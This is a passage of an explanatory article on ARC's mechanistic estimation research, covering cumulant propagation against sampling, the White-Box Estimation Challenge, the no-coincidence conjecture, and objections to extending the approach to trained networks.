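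The method is faster than sampling because its error falls quickly with each additional order. Tracking cumulants up to order K reduces the mean squared error to around 1/n^K. Sampling would need n^K runs to match that, or n^(K+2) steps, while the basic version of the method takes n^(K+1). From the third order on, storing the cumulants more compactly reduces the steps by another factor of n. If the target error lies between the errors reached by two consecutive orders, you have to use the higher order, which can multiply the steps by up to n, so the theorem guarantees a speedup of only one factor of n.

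The theorem assumes that the number of layers stays fixed while the width grows. It also requires the target ε² to shrink at least as fast as 1/n², but no faster than some power of 1/n. For looser targets, Wu and colleagues prove only that their method matches sampling. The proof covers only polynomial functions, which excludes max(0, z), although they believe it can be extended. The error is also an average over random networks, so the estimate could still be poor for a particular set of weights.

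The experiments did use max(0, z). They tested networks up to 256 wide with 2 to 12 hidden layers, and treated the averages of about 17 billion samples as the correct answers. At width 256, the best versions did about 1,000 times better than sampling on networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times better on networks with four, or in some cases more than 100. With eight layers, the fourth-order version did worse than sampling.

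The method's error grows with depth because each layer adds to the errors from earlier layers, whereas the error of sampling stays the same. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error is at most a constant times (L/n)^K for L hidden layers, and their measurements roughly agree. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the method often takes longer to run than sampling, because nobody has yet seriously tried to optimise it for real hardware.

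The method helps most with rare events. To test this, the researchers replaced the last max function with a threshold that outputs 1 when a sum exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. A normally distributed sum with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.6 exceeds 3 about three times in ten million. Calculating this probability with the formula takes no more work than calculating a probability of one half.

A sampler with 5,695 runs does worse than always guessing 0 once the probability falls below 1 in 5,695. With about the same number of operations, third-order propagation had a typical error of less than 30% for probabilities a hundred times lower, about 1 in 570,000. It remained more accurate than sampling and three other methods until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than 1 in 5,695.

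ARC would most like to use this to estimate how often an AI system does something catastrophic, even if the system never does it in testing.

ARC also reports mechanistic algorithms that compete with sampling on problems other than networks. They estimate the fraction of inputs that satisfy a random logical formula, and the permanent of a random matrix of 1s and −1s. The permanent has the same formula as the determinant, but with every term added instead of some subtracted. In all these problems the parameters are random and the estimator needs no advice.

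### A contest at greater depth

In May 2026 ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd opened a competition, the White-Box Estimation Challenge, to find better estimation algorithms for random networks. The rules allowed sampling, but ARC wrote that it strongly expected the best algorithms to avoid it. AIcrowd scores each entry by multiplying its squared error by the share of the computing budget it uses, or by a set minimum share if it uses less than that. Lower scores are better.

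The first main phase used networks 256 wide and 32 layers deep, much deeper than those in the paper. The best published entries were not mechanistic. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes one of them, which runs every network on the same carefully spaced inputs. It scored 1.55 × 10^−7 on the 50 public networks, 4.2 times better than a Monte Carlo reference.

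The inputs come from 129 sets of 256 perpendicular directions in 256-dimensional space. Any two directions from different sets meet at the same angle, and each direction is included with its opposite, which makes 66,048 inputs. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) reports that another contestant proved that, for infinitely wide networks, no fixed set of 66,048 points with nonnegative weights can improve on this one by more than about 0.02%.

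An infinitely wide random network is a Gaussian process, so this is close to O'Hagan's problem, with the prior set by how the organisers drew the weights. The solution can pick its points without random bits, although some entrants rotated the whole set at random. Even without randomness, this is still sampling, because these entries rely on the network behaving on other inputs much as it does on the ones tested.

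| Phase 1 entry | Score on public networks |
|---|---|
| Monte Carlo reference | 6.5 × 10^−7 |
| Fixed points | 1.6 × 10^−7 |
| Fixed points, corrected partway through the network | 0.9 × 10^−7 |
| Improved cumulant propagation | 17 × 10^−7 |
| Leading entry, method unpublished | 0.2 × 10^−7 |

The third and fourth rows come from the same team. Its mechanistic entry cut the error of third-order propagation by 77% on a set of test networks, but the remaining error was still about eight times that of the fixed points. The team's better entry used propagation through the first nine layers to correct the averages from the fixed points.

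jamesrahenry also measured the depth at which sampling overtakes a simple mechanistic estimate given the same amount of computation. It was below 24 layers for networks 64 wide, about 32 layers at width 256, and at least 48 at width 1,024. The first phase therefore took place almost exactly where the two methods break even. The second phase uses networks 1,024 wide and 16 layers deep, as AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* announced, and closes on 17 October 2026. On these measurements, mechanistic methods should beat plain sampling there, though the fixed points are a stronger rival.

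The first phase is weak evidence about what is possible. The census is one participant's summary, written with the help of a language model, and the organisers had not announced the held-out results when it appeared in August. The published methods are also a biased selection. jamesrahenry cites a contestant in the original version, *A technique census of Phase 1*, who looked through 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that scored better than their own. Nearly all of those were undocumented, so their methods may or may not be mechanistic.

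### Does every coincidence have a short explanation?

For functions that aren't random, the matching sampling principle depends on a more general belief, which ARC calls the no-coincidence principle. Under this principle, if something happens despite looking extremely unlikely from a simple calculation, there should be a fairly short explanation for it. ARC notes that the mathematician Timothy Gowers has asked the related question of why mathematicians believe some unproved statements.

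ARC turned one case of this into a precise conjecture in 2025. It concerns reversible circuits, which send different inputs to different outputs, with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. Such a circuit is called special if no input ending in n zeros has an output ending in n zeros. In a random circuit, each of the 2^(2n) inputs ending in n zeros has about a 1 in 2^n chance of an output that does too, so there should be about 2^n such cases. For n = 10, that is 1,024 cases, and the probability of having none is about 10^−445. So if a circuit is special, either something about its design makes it so or it is an extremely unlikely coincidence.

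The computational no-coincidence conjecture is that there is an efficient checker that accepts every special circuit when given the right advice for that circuit, and rejects 99% of random circuits whatever advice it is given. The length of the advice must be polynomial in the circuit's size. The advice only has to identify something that hardly any random circuit has, not prove that the circuit is special.

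The conjecture is believable because it requires the checker to reject only 99% of random circuits. If the checker had to reject every circuit that isn't special, the advice would amount to a short proof, and NP would equal coNP, which most researchers doubt. Nobody has proved or refuted the 99% version. John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson suggested in 2025 that certain wide random networks could replace random circuits, because their outputs on different inputs are nearly independent.

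An apparent counterexample comes from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be rewritten so that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than from running it. Somebody could disguise a special circuit this way, and nobody who looked at the result would find out why it was special. But the explanation would still exist, because the advice could consist of the original circuit, its explanation and the coin flips used to disguise it. The example therefore casts more doubt on whether explanations can be found than on whether they exist. For this reason, a researcher at ARC argues for recording a network's structure while training creates it, instead of searching for it afterwards.

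### Networks that have learned something

Cumulant propagation works on random networks because the low-order cumulants matter most. Training can make particular high-order cumulants matter just as much, and a method that drops them will give inaccurate estimates. ARC suspects that advice, updated slightly after each training step, could specify which ones to track, but it hasn't yet shown how to do this.

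The most advanced attempt in *Competing with sampling* concerned networks with a single, very wide hidden layer, where the first set of weights is random and only the second is trained. The advice consists of the coefficients of a polynomial that approximates the network. ARC believed that an algorithm could learn these coefficients during training, but had only partly solved how to calculate the average from them efficiently.

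Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton reported in 2025 that the best method for estimating the probability of rare outputs from small trained language models was importance sampling, which searches for inputs likely to produce the rare output and corrects for having favoured them. Methods that fitted a distribution to the model's internal values came second. Hilton concluded in his talk *Low probability estimation* that methods that use the model's internals still beat naive sampling.

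A researcher who left ARC in 2025 raised several objections to extending the programme to trained networks. One is that mathematicians have used heuristic arguments for centuries without anyone writing down formal rules for them, so a general language for explanations would be revolutionary. Another is that some behaviour has no explanation inside the network. For example, a language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text does the same. If an estimator can use this as an unexplained assumption, it could also assume that "the model behaves well in tests", which would leave the behaviour that matters unexplained.

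ARC answers the second objection by treating the data and the network differently. An estimator may learn facts about the data from samples, because nothing has selected the data to be misleading, whereas training selects weights that make the network look good. Given those facts, the estimator must explain everything the network does. In ARC's example, the inputs are normal with a known variance and an unknown mean. You estimate the mean from T samples, then use that estimate to calculate the average output. For max(0, x), with a true mean of 0 and a variance of 1, this gives a squared error of about 0.25/T, compared with 0.34/T for running the samples through the function.

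This seems to me a reasonable answer when the data are that simple, but it is much less clear how to list the facts about ordinary text without including the behaviour that needs explaining. The former researcher also worried that a search for explanations would waste effort. For example, a model might have learned separately that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, and the search might use all its resources deriving both facts from gravity, even though the model never made that connection.

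ARC now plans to avoid the problem by asking for one explanation, about as long as the network's own description, that helps answer typical questions about the network. The estimator would handle unimportant details by calculating for longer. Nobody has tested this on a network of any complexity. The same researcher at ARC says the group doesn't fully understand any non-trivial example of turning structure into advice, and writes that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".
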